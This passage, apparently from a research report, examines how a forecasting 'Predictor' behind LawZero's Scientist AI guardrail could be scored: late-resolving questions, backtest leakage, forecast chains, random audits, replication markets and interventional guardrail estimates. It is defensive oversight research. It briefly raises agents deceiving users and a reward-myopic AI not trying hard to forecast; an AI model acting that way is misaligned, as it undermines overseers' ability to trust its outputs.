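Bengio and colleagues separately require the data to be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows without limit, it must reveal as much about the causal model as all observable facts would. But this requirement doesn't limit how much data may be needed, and any actual dataset is finite. They compare the Predictor's possible overconfidence on rare questions to overconfidence in established scientific theories that failed when experiments reached previously untested conditions.

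An engineer could reply that a dam's failure results from the combined effects of friction, water pressure and the strength of concrete, and that a laboratory can shake wet soil without waiting for an earthquake to hit a waterlogged dam. This is the best case for LawZero's approach, since breaking an event into parts often lets us use evidence from elsewhere when the record lacks the combination itself. The approach is harder to apply to the motives of a new AI agent, because it's less clear what the parts are or whether anyone has tested them.

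The requirement is also more plausible at some levels than at others. At the level of physics, a new agent almost certainly shares its mechanisms with past computers, but nobody can work out from physics whether it will deceive its users. A statement such as "agents that pass this test behave well in use" would be much more useful, but it might stop being true if developers changed how they train the agents.

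Porter discusses a similar assumption in medicine. If a study includes no treated women, researchers can still estimate the treatment's average effect by assuming it is the same for women as for men. Porter calls such assumptions "particularly dangerous" because they extend to cases with no data, and recommends adopting them only with solid background knowledge. LawZero's requirement similarly needs support from outside the record for each kind of question people apply it to.

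The clearest evidence against the requirement would be a relationship that held throughout the past data and then broke down although none of its causes had changed. This is hard to establish, since a defender can always propose an unmeasured cause, and will sometimes be right. But if defenders explain every failure by proposing a new hidden cause, the requirement no longer rules anything out. The Predictor's stated uncertainty may also leave out the possibility of a failure, because if every causal model it considers satisfies the requirement, its posterior gives no probability to a future that violates it.

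A more practical test is to train a Predictor on data up to some date and score it on what happened afterwards. Frequent confident mistakes would count against the approach, although they could also mean that the Predictor had too little data or training. Good predictions would support the mechanisms involved in the later events, within the range of conditions that occurred.

A falling ball shows how much can depend on that range. Suppose air resistance keeps the ball from falling faster than 40 metres per second. For a drop of 2 metres, a formula that leaves out air resistance gives a time of 0.64 seconds, which is right to within about a thousandth of a second. No stopwatch test on drops of that size would reveal the error. For a drop of 2 kilometres, the formula gives 20 seconds, but the ball takes about 53.

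## Questions that resolve late

You can test a formula for how long a ball takes to fall 2 kilometres in under a minute by dropping one. Checking a forecast that a dam will still be standing in 2090 takes more than sixty years. Lateness is the mildest obstacle to resolution, because people only have to wait and make sure that somebody checks the outcome. But the dam's owner has to decide this year whether to reinforce it, long before anyone knows which forecast was best.

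### The age of the record

When a forecaster looks *h* years ahead, the answer takes *h* years to arrive. If the forecaster's record began at time *s* and it is now time *t*, every forecast with a score satisfies

*h* ≤ *t* − *s*.

In December 2026, a model released in January 2026 has no scored forecast longer than eleven months. Its first fifty-year forecasts will resolve in 2076.

Scored forecasts are also scarce at horizons just within the limit. Suppose a team asks a model 1,000 questions a year at each horizon from one to ten years. After ten years, about 9,000 of the one-year forecasts have scores, but only 1,000 of the nine-year forecasts do. Those 1,000 were all made in the first year, so they come from the oldest version of the model and start from the same point in history.

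*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public benchmark that asks some of its questions at eight horizons, from 7 days to ten years. The first results covered horizons of up to 180 days. The first forecasts date from mid-2024, so the three-year answers will arrive in mid-2027 and the ten-year answers in 2034. They will be used to score models such as GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The benchmark's grant pays for its upkeep until at least mid-2027, and scoring after the grant ends will need other funding.

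Current claims about AI forecasters also rest on short records. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A system joins the main ranking 50 days after its developers submit it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the questions have resolved and that most of those have the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the dates support its objection. Other question sets also have short horizons. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions, all due to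 resolve within about three months. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model on real outcomes, with horizons from days to several weeks.

A question can also take longer to resolve one way than the other. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests predictions of whether policy proposals will pass. Researchers can see at once that a bill has passed, but they can't count it as failed until the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. Among proposals recent enough to give a fair test, the researchers found only three failures. They can't score another 68 predictions until the current US Congress adjourns in January 2027.

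Short-term and long-term questions often differ only in when they resolve. A ForecastBench question about whether protests in Niger will have increased by 10% can have a horizon of a week or ten years, with the same wording and data source. But next week's protests depend mostly on existing grievances, while those in ten years may depend on a government yet to be elected. Accuracy tends to fall as the horizon lengthens, even in the simulated worlds of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), and a record of short-term forecasts doesn't show how much it falls.

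### Testing on a past the model has not seen

Backtesting lets researchers evaluate a system without waiting for questions to resolve. They pick a past date, give the system only what people could have known then, and ask about later events whose outcomes are already known. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why backtesting is hard to trust. They regard live testing as the gold standard but note that it can take months or years.

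The main problem is leakage, where information from after the chosen date reaches the forecaster. A model trained in 2026 has read about the fifty years after 1976, and according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling it to pretend otherwise does not reliably remove what it knows. Search tools also leak. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date took on its political meaning only in January 2021.

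The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher reuses an old question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question has already resolved can conclude that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another were easy for this reason. They recommend using only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the time of the test.

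Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related fault. Few people would have asked beforehand whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, so asking suggests that one did. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset that includes this one are too specific in the same way.

Even a small leak can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If partial memory of news reports moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, and the model has made three quarters of the possible gain. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result and also examines the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its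 training cut-off. The paper applies a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cut-off, so that no answer could have leaked. The check still indicated leakage in four of the five, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cut-off.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects, however many questions researchers add. Researchers need outside information, such as a comparable model whose training ended earlier, or a known cut-off date at which they can look for a sudden jump in errors. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that had looked suspicious.

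Later data do not always help a forecaster. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compares versions of market-forecasting models from different years. In 56 of 65 combinations of market and model, investing on the forecasts of later versions did worse than investing on those of the version from the time of the forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) adds that probing can show that a model could use knowledge of the future, but only a comparison of forecasts can show that it does. Economic statistics provide so few data points that this comparison has little statistical power.

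A test without leakage can still be unrepresentative. Paleka and colleagues note that a model may copy human forecasts from its training data, and that about half of ForecastBench's questions came from a single database of conflicts and protests. An average Brier score can also fail to reflect skill at predicting rare events, a skill that matters for a guardrail. In a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses 50% on the rest scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no special insight into the rare events can get a better score, about 0.10, by doing moderately well on the others.

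### Models that know only old text

Researchers can disguise past events, as *SocietyBench* (2026) does by replacing every name and shifting every date. A fifty-year test would have to disguise events as recognizable as a world war. Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before the chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Only the older cut-offs allow horizons of fifty years or more.

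*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, with the sharpest rise for the 1950s and 1960s, after which the measure levelled off. These results don't yet show how well the model forecasts, because the measure depends partly on unfamiliar vocabulary and the test includes only events that happened, so a model isn't penalised for expecting events that didn't happen. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts get worse at longer horizons.

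According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as doubtful and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. But Levine and colleagues report that the model also learned some details of that war and of the division of Germany, because their filter let some post-1930 text through.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie, their own TypewriterLM and other historical models for such leaks. Even under lenient grading, no model explained more than 0.9% of the events after its cut-off. But the best version of TypewriterLM gave a correct account and year for only 6.2% of the events before 1913, so its failure to explain a later event is weak evidence that the event was missing from its training text. They traced two leaks to library records that date a journal by the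 year it began, one of which had let in a volume that mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They name retrospective forecasting as a possible future use of these models.

Even with a perfectly clean model, there is too little history to test fifty-year forecasts well. Since 1913 there have been only two fifty-year periods that don't overlap, and in each, a few events influenced almost everything else. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on whether a war breaks out, and the chance of war is 50%. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Reckless forecasters who are certain of war or certain of peace get 0 if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, so if there are some of each, one of them will top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which is easy for one-month horizons but nearly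 impossible for fifty-year ones.

Zhang and Stadie point out that a truly clean model would be too outdated to stand in for the one people want to check. A good fifty-year record for a 1913 model would therefore be better evidence for the training method than for any particular modern system. LawZero could run such a test, since its Predictor's data are supposed to record when each source made each claim. The result would support Scientist AI only if the method worked as well on today's data and the mechanisms behind the next fifty years resembled those behind the last hundred. The researchers would also know what happened after 1913, and might choose a training method that happened to suit those events.

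### Chains of forecasts

The other way to shorten the wait is to score a forecast against a later one. If a forecaster thinks next month's forecast is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, today's should be 30%. A forecaster who expects next month's forecast to be higher or lower, on average, than today's already has a reason to change today's.

In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun applies this to an AI that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Such an AI has little reason to try hard to forecast an election three months away. So in August its developers ask it to predict its September forecast, which will predict its October forecast. Each month they reward the AI for how closely its previous forecast matches the new one. In November they score the last forecast against the result. A comment on *Higher-order forecasts*, a post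 on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar chain with yearly links for events as distant as 2050.

The last link, between the final forecast and the outcome, is essential. Suppose three systems forecast whether each of 100 events will happen in ten years, and 30 do. Each system gives all 100 events the same probability and updates it once a year, making ten forecasts in all. Nine links connect each forecast to the next, and the tenth connects the final forecast to the outcome.

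| System | First forecast | Last forecast | Squared error at each of the first nine links | Brier score of the last forecast | Brier score of the first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Always says 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rises by 2 points a year | 10% | 28% | 0.0004 | 0.2104 | 0.25 |

A system that always predicts 10% has a perfect score for nine years, and so does one that always predicts 30%. Arun acknowledges that without the true answer at the end, an AI could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with later ones.

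The third system is off by only 2 points at each link, including the last, but the errors add up to 20 points over the whole chain. Arun distinguishes such errors from a lack of skill at predicting the event, which enters the chain only once. Training can correct a steady drift because part of it shows up at every link, whereas the constant 10% shows no error to correct until the events resolve.

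People can test ten-year forecasts within a year by using different questions for each stage of the ten years. Questions that resolve next year show whether one-year forecasts match outcomes, questions with two years to go show whether two-year forecasts match the forecasts made a year later, and so on. If every stage matches on average, the average ten-year forecast is right too, assuming that today's ten-year questions will behave in their final year like the questions now in theirs. This test would expose a system that always forecasts 10% within a year, if about 30% of the events now coming due happen. The assumption may be reasonable for dams if the climate and the standard of maintenance stay much the same. It is weaker for the behaviour of AI agents in 2036, because the questions now coming due concern very different systems.

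Until a question from a prediction market resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the market's latest crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. This argument supports the method better for a question due next week than for one due in 2040, where a system could score well by sharing the crowd's mistakes.

An early warning sign can also serve as a link. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, Tereick proposes scoring forecasters on a related event that resolves sooner. For example, visible cracks within five years might stand in for a dam's failure within fifty. Suppose 10% of dams will fail, and cracks appear early in 90% of those and 20% of the rest. A dam with early cracks then has a 33% chance of failing. People can score forecasts of the cracks after five years, but checking the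 33% figure for new dams takes the full fifty years.

The record therefore covers late questions only in part. The gap is practical, since each year of waiting extends the record's longest horizon by a year, but developers replace their models much faster than that. A slowly lengthening record is still useful for decisions that people can revisit, such as how often to inspect a dam. It comes too late for deciding where to build the dam or whether to publish an AI model, which developers cannot recall once others have copied it.

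## Questions that cost too much to resolve

Some questions could be answered today, but getting the answer is expensive. To learn about a crack deep in a dam's foundation, for example, the owner would have to drain the reservoir, go without the dam's electricity and hire a drilling crew.

Besides money, resolving a question can take months of skilled labour, as with repeating a psychology experiment, or a lot of computing power, as with finding the prime factors of a very large number. Finding out can also do harm. In LawZero's toxin example, a chemist could test whether the steps work by following them, but if they work, the chemist then has the toxin. Other tests use up whatever they test. A manufacturer that struck every match to check that it lit would have none left to sell.

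Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on the budget and the date. Answering 10,000 questions at $5,000 each takes $50 million, which a government could afford but a small nonprofit could not. A later date may also make resolution more likely, because tests get cheaper. Some questions stay unanswered even when the money is available, because the answer is worth less than it costs. If draining the reservoir costs $20 million and knowing about the crack could save the owner at most $5 million, the owner probably won't drain it.

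### Random audits

In a random audit, auditors check the forecasts by getting answers to only a sample of the 10,000 questions. The world model first gives a probability for every question, and the auditors store these forecasts. They then assign each question a known, nonzero chance of selection and let a random number generator draw the sample. They pay for an answer to every question drawn, however awkward it is. Finally, they weight each answer by one over its question's chance of selection.

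Suppose the auditors have $1 million, enough for 200 questions. Each question has a 2% chance of selection, so each answer counts as 50. The world model's average forecast over the 10,000 questions is 0.70, but the true answer is yes for only 6,000 of them, a share of 0.60. A typical audit finds about 120 yes answers, which stand for 6,000. The luck of the draw adds a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07.

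An audit that finds a share of 0.60 therefore shows that the forecasts are too high on average, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The margin depends on how many questions are audited and hardly at all on how many there are in total. Auditing 200 questions out of a million would give about the same margin.

The general formula for the share of yes answers among *N* questions is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ over the audited questions,

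where *y*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *π*ᵢ is the question's chance of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A question with a 2% chance gets into one audit in fifty and counts fifty times when it does, so over many possible draws it counts once on average. Replacing *y*ᵢ with the squared error of each forecast gives the Brier score for the whole list.

An audit creates overlap by design. Reweighting an ordinary record requires estimating the weights, which may have no upper limit. It also requires assuming that resolved and unresolved questions with the same features are alike. Auditors choose each question's chance of being selected, so they know the weights exactly and can cap them. They also don't need to know which features matter, because the selection doesn't depend on any of them.

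Even a very small chance of an audit gives forecasters a reason to be honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) explains that multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant doesn't change which forecast has the best expected score. With a 2% chance of an audit, every forecast's expected penalty shrinks to a fiftieth, but forecasters still minimize it by reporting their real opinion. The reward for working hard on a question also shrinks to a fiftieth, unless the prize is made fifty times larger. The selection of questions to audit must also be unpredictable, or forecasters will work only on the ones they expect to be chosen.

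### Rare errors

A sample of 200 measures the average error well but can easily miss rare errors. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 forecasts are at 99%, and 25 of these turn out wrong when only about five should. Auditors who give every question the same chance of being picked will probably find none of the 25. They can do much better by sampling confident forecasts more heavily, though this makes the overall estimate a little less precise.

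| Audit of 200 questions | Confident forecasts audited | Other forecasts audited | Chance of missing all 25 errors | Margin on the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every question | About 10 of 500 | About 190 of 9,500 | 60% | 0.07 |
| Half the audits on confident forecasts | 100 of 500 | 100 of 9,500 | 0.3% | 0.09 |

When half of the 200 audits go to confident forecasts, each answer about a confident forecast has a weight of 5 and every other answer has a weight of 95. If the auditors find 95 yes answers among the 100 confident forecasts and 58 among the other 100, they estimate the overall share of yes answers as (95 × 5 + 58 × 95) / 10,000, or about 0.60.

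Auditing is practical for errors that affect one confident forecast in twenty, but a guardrail may need a far lower error rate. If one in 10,000 of its safety judgements is wrong, auditors must check about 30,000 judgements to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At $5,000 per audit, this would cost $150 million.

Audits could also help with the limits on computation. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every query, but if a long calculation approximated it more closely than the Predictor does, LawZero could run that calculation on 200 random queries. This would show how far the Predictor is, on average, from the better approximation, though not how far either is from the posterior.

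### The replication of scientific claims

Social science has produced thousands of questions that are expensive to answer, such as whether an effect reported in a paper would appear again in new data. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called SCORE to find out how well people and machines can predict the answers. The programme took claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers were involved.

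*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes Replication Markets, a forecasting project within SCORE whose design came close to a random audit. Participants traded shares in 3,000 claims. If a replication team tested a claim, "yes" shares paid out if it held up and "no" shares if it failed. Shares in untested claims paid nothing. The organisers expected about 100 direct replications, or one claim in thirty, and didn't know which claims the replication teams would choose. They planned about $900 in prizes for each resolved claim, or $30 for each claim on the list. In the early rounds they also asked participants to guess which claims would be tested, partly to learn whether the selection was predictable.

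The pandemic delayed the replications, and when Gordon finished in 2021 there were no results to score the forecasts against. The meaning of the questions had also changed, because from the sixth of ten rounds a test on suitable existing data counted as a replication too. Organisers who can't wait could settle such a market on its own final price, but they would not learn whether that price was right.

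Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published the replication results in April 2026, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. From a random selection of 1,500 papers, replication teams began work on 198 and finished 164. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

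The 1,500 papers were sampled at random, but which 164 of them were tested depended on time, cost and whether a suitable team wanted the job. Psychology made up 25% of the 1,500 papers and 35% of the 164. Weighting each discipline's result by its share of the original sample corrects for this, and changes the overall figure only from 49% to 50%. Correcting for cost is harder. Tyner and colleagues name feasibility as the main selection effect, and note that expensive studies could plausibly hold up more often, less often or equally often.

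If the 164 tested papers had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error would have been about 8 percentage points. Without any assumption about the 1,336 untested papers, the share of the 1,500 that would hold up could be anywhere from 5% to 94%. Few people would expect either extreme, but without a completed random audit, ruling them out requires an argument that the untested papers resemble the tested ones.

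### How good the forecasts were

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, but these could be checked against only 37 high-powered replications. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, a project in which small groups discussed each claim. With 37 cases, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points.

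SCORE also had forecasters assess 100 claims from early papers about COVID-19. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), researchers chose which claims to test and ran replications of 35, of which 29 had enough statistical power to use. The final market prices were on the right side of 50% for 20 of the 29. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right for 19. The organisers had set the starting prices from the strength of the original statistical evidence, and those prices were on the right side of 50% for 22, so trading did not visibly improve on them.

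The forecasters' average error is easier to see. Gordon pooled 103 replications from four earlier projects and found that forecasts of success were about 10 points too high on average. In Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, market prices implied that 70% of 28 well-known experiments would replicate, and 57% did. With 28 studies, chance alone could produce a gap of that size, but the gap is in the same direction as Gordon's. Having students carry out replications as part of their courses and theses, as this project did at the University of Hong Kong, is one way to make resolution cheaper.

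Automated systems have had difficulty with these questions. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's automated systems failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public competition with somewhat better results. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25, the Brier score for answering 50% every time, but all fifteen teams in the second round had a model that did.

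### When answers get cheaper

The answer to a question about recent news is usually public, but looking it up takes time. Bosse and colleagues found that a careful person needs 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, their 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. They instead used three AI agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve the questions, and added an agent running on a different model for the 131 questions on which the three disagreed.

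Bosse and colleagues checked the agents' accuracy by having a human expert resolve 100 randomly chosen questions. The expert found four mistakes, from which they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Two of the mistakes were wrong answers, and the other two were questions that the agents should have cancelled because the necessary data had never appeared. The three Gemini agents would not have cancelled any questions on their own. They tended to accept search results at face value, and the two with identical instructions disagreed with each other less often than with the third, so adding more copies of the same agent would probably catch few further mistakes.

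A resolver's error rate of 5% has little effect on an average over many questions, but it can invalidate a check on confident forecasts. If exactly 990 of 1,000 forecasts of 99% come true, and the resolver gets a random 5% of answers wrong, it will record about 59 misses, of which only nine or ten are real. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will then seem to be right 94% of the time. A person could recheck all 59 in about 13 hours, which would remove nearly all the false misses.

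A fall in cost can also make old forecasts useful. A mathematical conjecture is already true or false, but spending money may not be enough to get a proof. If a person or an AI system finds a proof or a counterexample, anyone who recorded a probability beforehand can score that forecast.

The conjectures that resolve first may be the easier ones, so they can't be treated as a random sample. If counterexamples were much easier to find than proofs, the resolved conjectures would also be disproportionately false. Developers can't fairly score a model on the solved problems if it was trained on the new proofs, but they can record its forecasts for the problems that remain open. LawZero could do this with its Predictor.

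### Panels of judges

When a test is too expensive and the answer can't be looked up, people can ask a panel to decide. Three engineers could study a dam's inspection records for a day and vote on whether the foundation has a crack. This is far cheaper than drilling, but a forecaster scored on the panel's verdicts has a reason to predict what the engineers will say, even when they are wrong.

Participants in the repliCATS groups read a paper, gave private estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Groups with an accuracy of 68% would have answered about a third of the questions wrongly if their judgments had been used in place of the replications.

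Adding judges helps less when their judgments aren't independent. Five independent judges, each right 61% of the time, would reach the correct majority verdict 70% of the time. In the COVID-19 study, experienced participants were right 61% of the time individually and 64% of the time when the organisers pooled each group's estimates. A sample of 29 claims is too small to measure the difference precisely, but one would expect only a small gain from judges who have read the same paper and discussed it.

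Judges can also agree because they share a convention. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 ways of deciding whether a study had replicated, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. One way was to ask raters for their subjective opinion, and the raters almost always followed statistical significance. Other raters might have used a different criterion and reached different verdicts on the same data.

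A bias shared by the whole panel does more lasting damage than random mistakes, which tend to average out over many questions. Suppose a panel answers yes to 70% of questions when the correct answer is yes for 57%. A perfectly calibrated world model's forecasts will look 13 points too low on average, and training the model on the panel's answers will make its forecasts worse.

Auditors can measure such a bias by combining a cheap resolver with an expensive one. In the example, they could use the cheap resolver on all 10,000 questions and the $5,000 test on a random 200, then subtract the cheap resolver's average error on those 200 from its overall result. If the cheap resolver is wrong 5% of the time, equally often in each direction, the margin of error shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03. If it is wrong 32% of the time, like the repliCATS groups, the margin grows to 0.08, and the auditors would do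 better to use the 200 test results alone.

### When the test does harm

People can therefore get overlap by spending more wherever the obstacle is money, labour or computation, up to the precision their resources allow. Harm is different because it grows with the number of tests, and checking a small risk takes many tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm from actions with a true risk of 0.1%, auditors must let about 3,000 of them go ahead, and should expect about three harms.

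If each harm is a deleted file with a backup, an AI agent's owner might accept the small losses and let some blocked actions through at random. But if the harms are deaths, the auditors have to set the chance of selection to zero, and then no weighting can make up for the missing answers, however large the budget. For the toxin, a chemist might try the same steps on a harmless relative of the compound. That would answer the question only for the relative, and someone would still have to argue that the two compounds behave alike.

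## Conditional questions whose condition may not come about

A conditional question asks for *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* given that *X* happens. An example is whether a dam will hold if an earthquake of magnitude 7 strikes nearby before 2040. The dam's owner can pay for drilling but has no way to cause the earthquake.

### Called-off bets

People can bet on such a question by agreeing to call the bet off if the condition fails. For example, an $80 ticket might pay $100 if the earthquake strikes and the dam holds, and nothing if it strikes and the dam fails. If no such earthquake strikes before 2040, the buyer gets the $80 back. Leaving interest aside, the ticket is worth buying for anyone who thinks the dam has more than an 80% chance of surviving the earthquake, however unlikely the earthquake is. A post titled *using betting markets to make decisions* suggests playing chess this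 way. Bettors back different moves, the player makes the move with the best odds, and everyone who backed another move gets a refund.

The Brier score works the same way. A small chance of being scored lowers the expected penalty but doesn't change the best forecast, as long as the forecaster can't influence whether *X* happens.

The unresolved cases don't bias this check, even if *X* and *Y* are closely connected, because the question is only about cases where *X* happens, and those are the ones that resolve. If a world model gives 70% to each of 1,000 conditional questions and 200 of the conditions come about, about 140 of those 200 should turn out yes. But questions with likely conditions will be overrepresented in the record. A thousand questions whose conditions have a 50% chance produce about 500 scores, while a thousand whose conditions have a 1% chance produce about ten.

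### Finding a condition and bringing it about

A low barometer reading often means that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one. Statisticians write *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability of *Y* if somebody brings *X* about, and a question about this probability is interventional. Anyone deciding whether to do *X* needs *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)), but a bet that is called off if *X* doesn't happen tests only *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* given that *X* happens.

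Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal effect. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Subtracting one forecast from the other therefore doesn't give the mandate's effect. *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that this is the endogeneity problem, which economists know from historical data, occurring in forecasts.

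An invented example shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose the next wave of infections has a 50% chance of being severe, and the government imposes a mandate in 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones. The mandate lowers the chance of high deaths from 80% to 60% in a severe wave and from 20% to 10% in a mild one. But the overall chance of high deaths is 55% given a mandate and 26% given none, because the government imposes mandates mostly in severe waves.

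Out of 1,000 such waves, 500 have a mandate. Of these, 450 are severe, 270 of them with high deaths, and 50 are mild, five of them with high deaths, so 275 of the 500 (55%) have high deaths. Of the 500 waves without a mandate, 50 are severe, 40 of them with high deaths, and 450 are mild, 90 of them with high deaths, so 130 of the 500 (26%) have high deaths. If the government imposed a mandate in all 1,000 waves, 350 would have high deaths, and if it never did, 500 would.

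| Chance of high deaths | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Given what the government happens to do, *P*(*Y* \| *X*) | 55% | 26% |
| If somebody settles the matter regardless of severity, *P*(*Y* \| do(*X*)) | 35% | 50% |

The conditional forecasts are correct and a long record would confirm them, but a minister who took them for effects would conclude that a mandate raises the risk by 29 points, when it lowers the risk by 15. On that same record, a forecaster who gave the interventional answers, 35% with a mandate and 50% without, would score worse than one who said 55% and 26%, with an average Brier score of 0.27 compared with 0.22.

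If people record how severe each wave was, they can compare waves with and without a mandate separately for severe and mild waves, then average the results, weighting each severity by its 50% chance. This gives the correct 35% and 50%. But it works only if severity is the only thing that influences both the mandate and the deaths, and if every combination of severity and mandate occurs. In the example, only 50 of the 1,000 waves are severe and have no mandate. If the government imposed a mandate in every severe wave, there would be no such waves, and the gap would be structural.

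Karger and colleagues propose instead asking forecasters for the probability of the outcome as things stand, and for its probability if the government implements the policy immediately with all else equal. Forecasters then don't have to consider what might have led the government to act. But the forecast for "as things stand" includes the chance that the government will adopt the policy anyway. In the example that forecast is 40.5%, so an immediate mandate seems to lower the risk by only 5.5 points. Karger and colleagues note this and suggest also asking for the probability without immediate implementation, which would give the full 15 points.

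The new wording makes the question clearer but doesn't guarantee that it will resolve. If the government doesn't act immediately, there is no outcome to score, and if it does act, it may do so because the wave is severe. Karger and colleagues therefore score forecasters against one another instead, as discussed later.

The two probabilities sometimes agree. Whether an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on how weak a dam is, so a record of dams in earthquakes tests both *P*(*Y* | *X*) and *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) fairly well. The probabilities tend to differ when *X* is a decision, because people usually make decisions for reasons connected with the outcome.

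### The two estimates behind a guardrail

Guardrail questions are interventional because the guardrail partly determines whether the action happens. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the Predictor estimates an action's likely benefits as well as harms, and designers set the safety thresholds in advance.

When the action is the release of an answer, LawZero wants two estimates: the chance of harm if the system releases the answer, and the chance if it withholds it. Bengio and colleagues compare these in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The system withholds the answer when

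log-odds of harm given do(release) − log-odds of harm given do(withhold) ≥ *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that the designers choose. In the toxin example, the chance of harm on release was 30%. If it were 1% otherwise, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

Because the rule compares odds as a ratio, it is strict about small risks. If the threshold is a doubling of the odds, the system withholds an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, but releases one that raises it from 50% to 60%. An error of 0.2 percentage points can therefore change the decision when the risk is small, and checking small probabilities requires the longest records.

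Each decision tests at most one of the two estimates. If the system withholds the answer, as in the toxin example, the estimated risk of releasing it goes untested. If the system releases the answer and harm follows, nobody sees whether the harm would have happened anyway.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where not answering is itself risky need a separate analysis. Someone who has just eaten a wild mushroom and asks whether it is poisonous may be harmed if the system doesn't answer.

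A system may be unsafe even if each individual estimate is correct. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, and these effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, and a risk of 0.01% becomes 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as an additional condition that developers must check or assume, and mention a running risk budget as one way to control it. The question "Will harm occur if we run this system under its guardrail for a year?" resolves only once a year for each system, so a track record on it would grow far more slowly than one on individual answers.

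### Outcomes only for what was allowed

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of harm is above 1%, and it reviews 10,000 actions. It estimates a risk of 0.1% for 9,000 of them and 20% for the other 1,000. It allows the 9,000, and nine of them cause harm, matching its estimate. The true risk of the blocked actions could be 0.1%, 20% or 90%, and the record would look the same.

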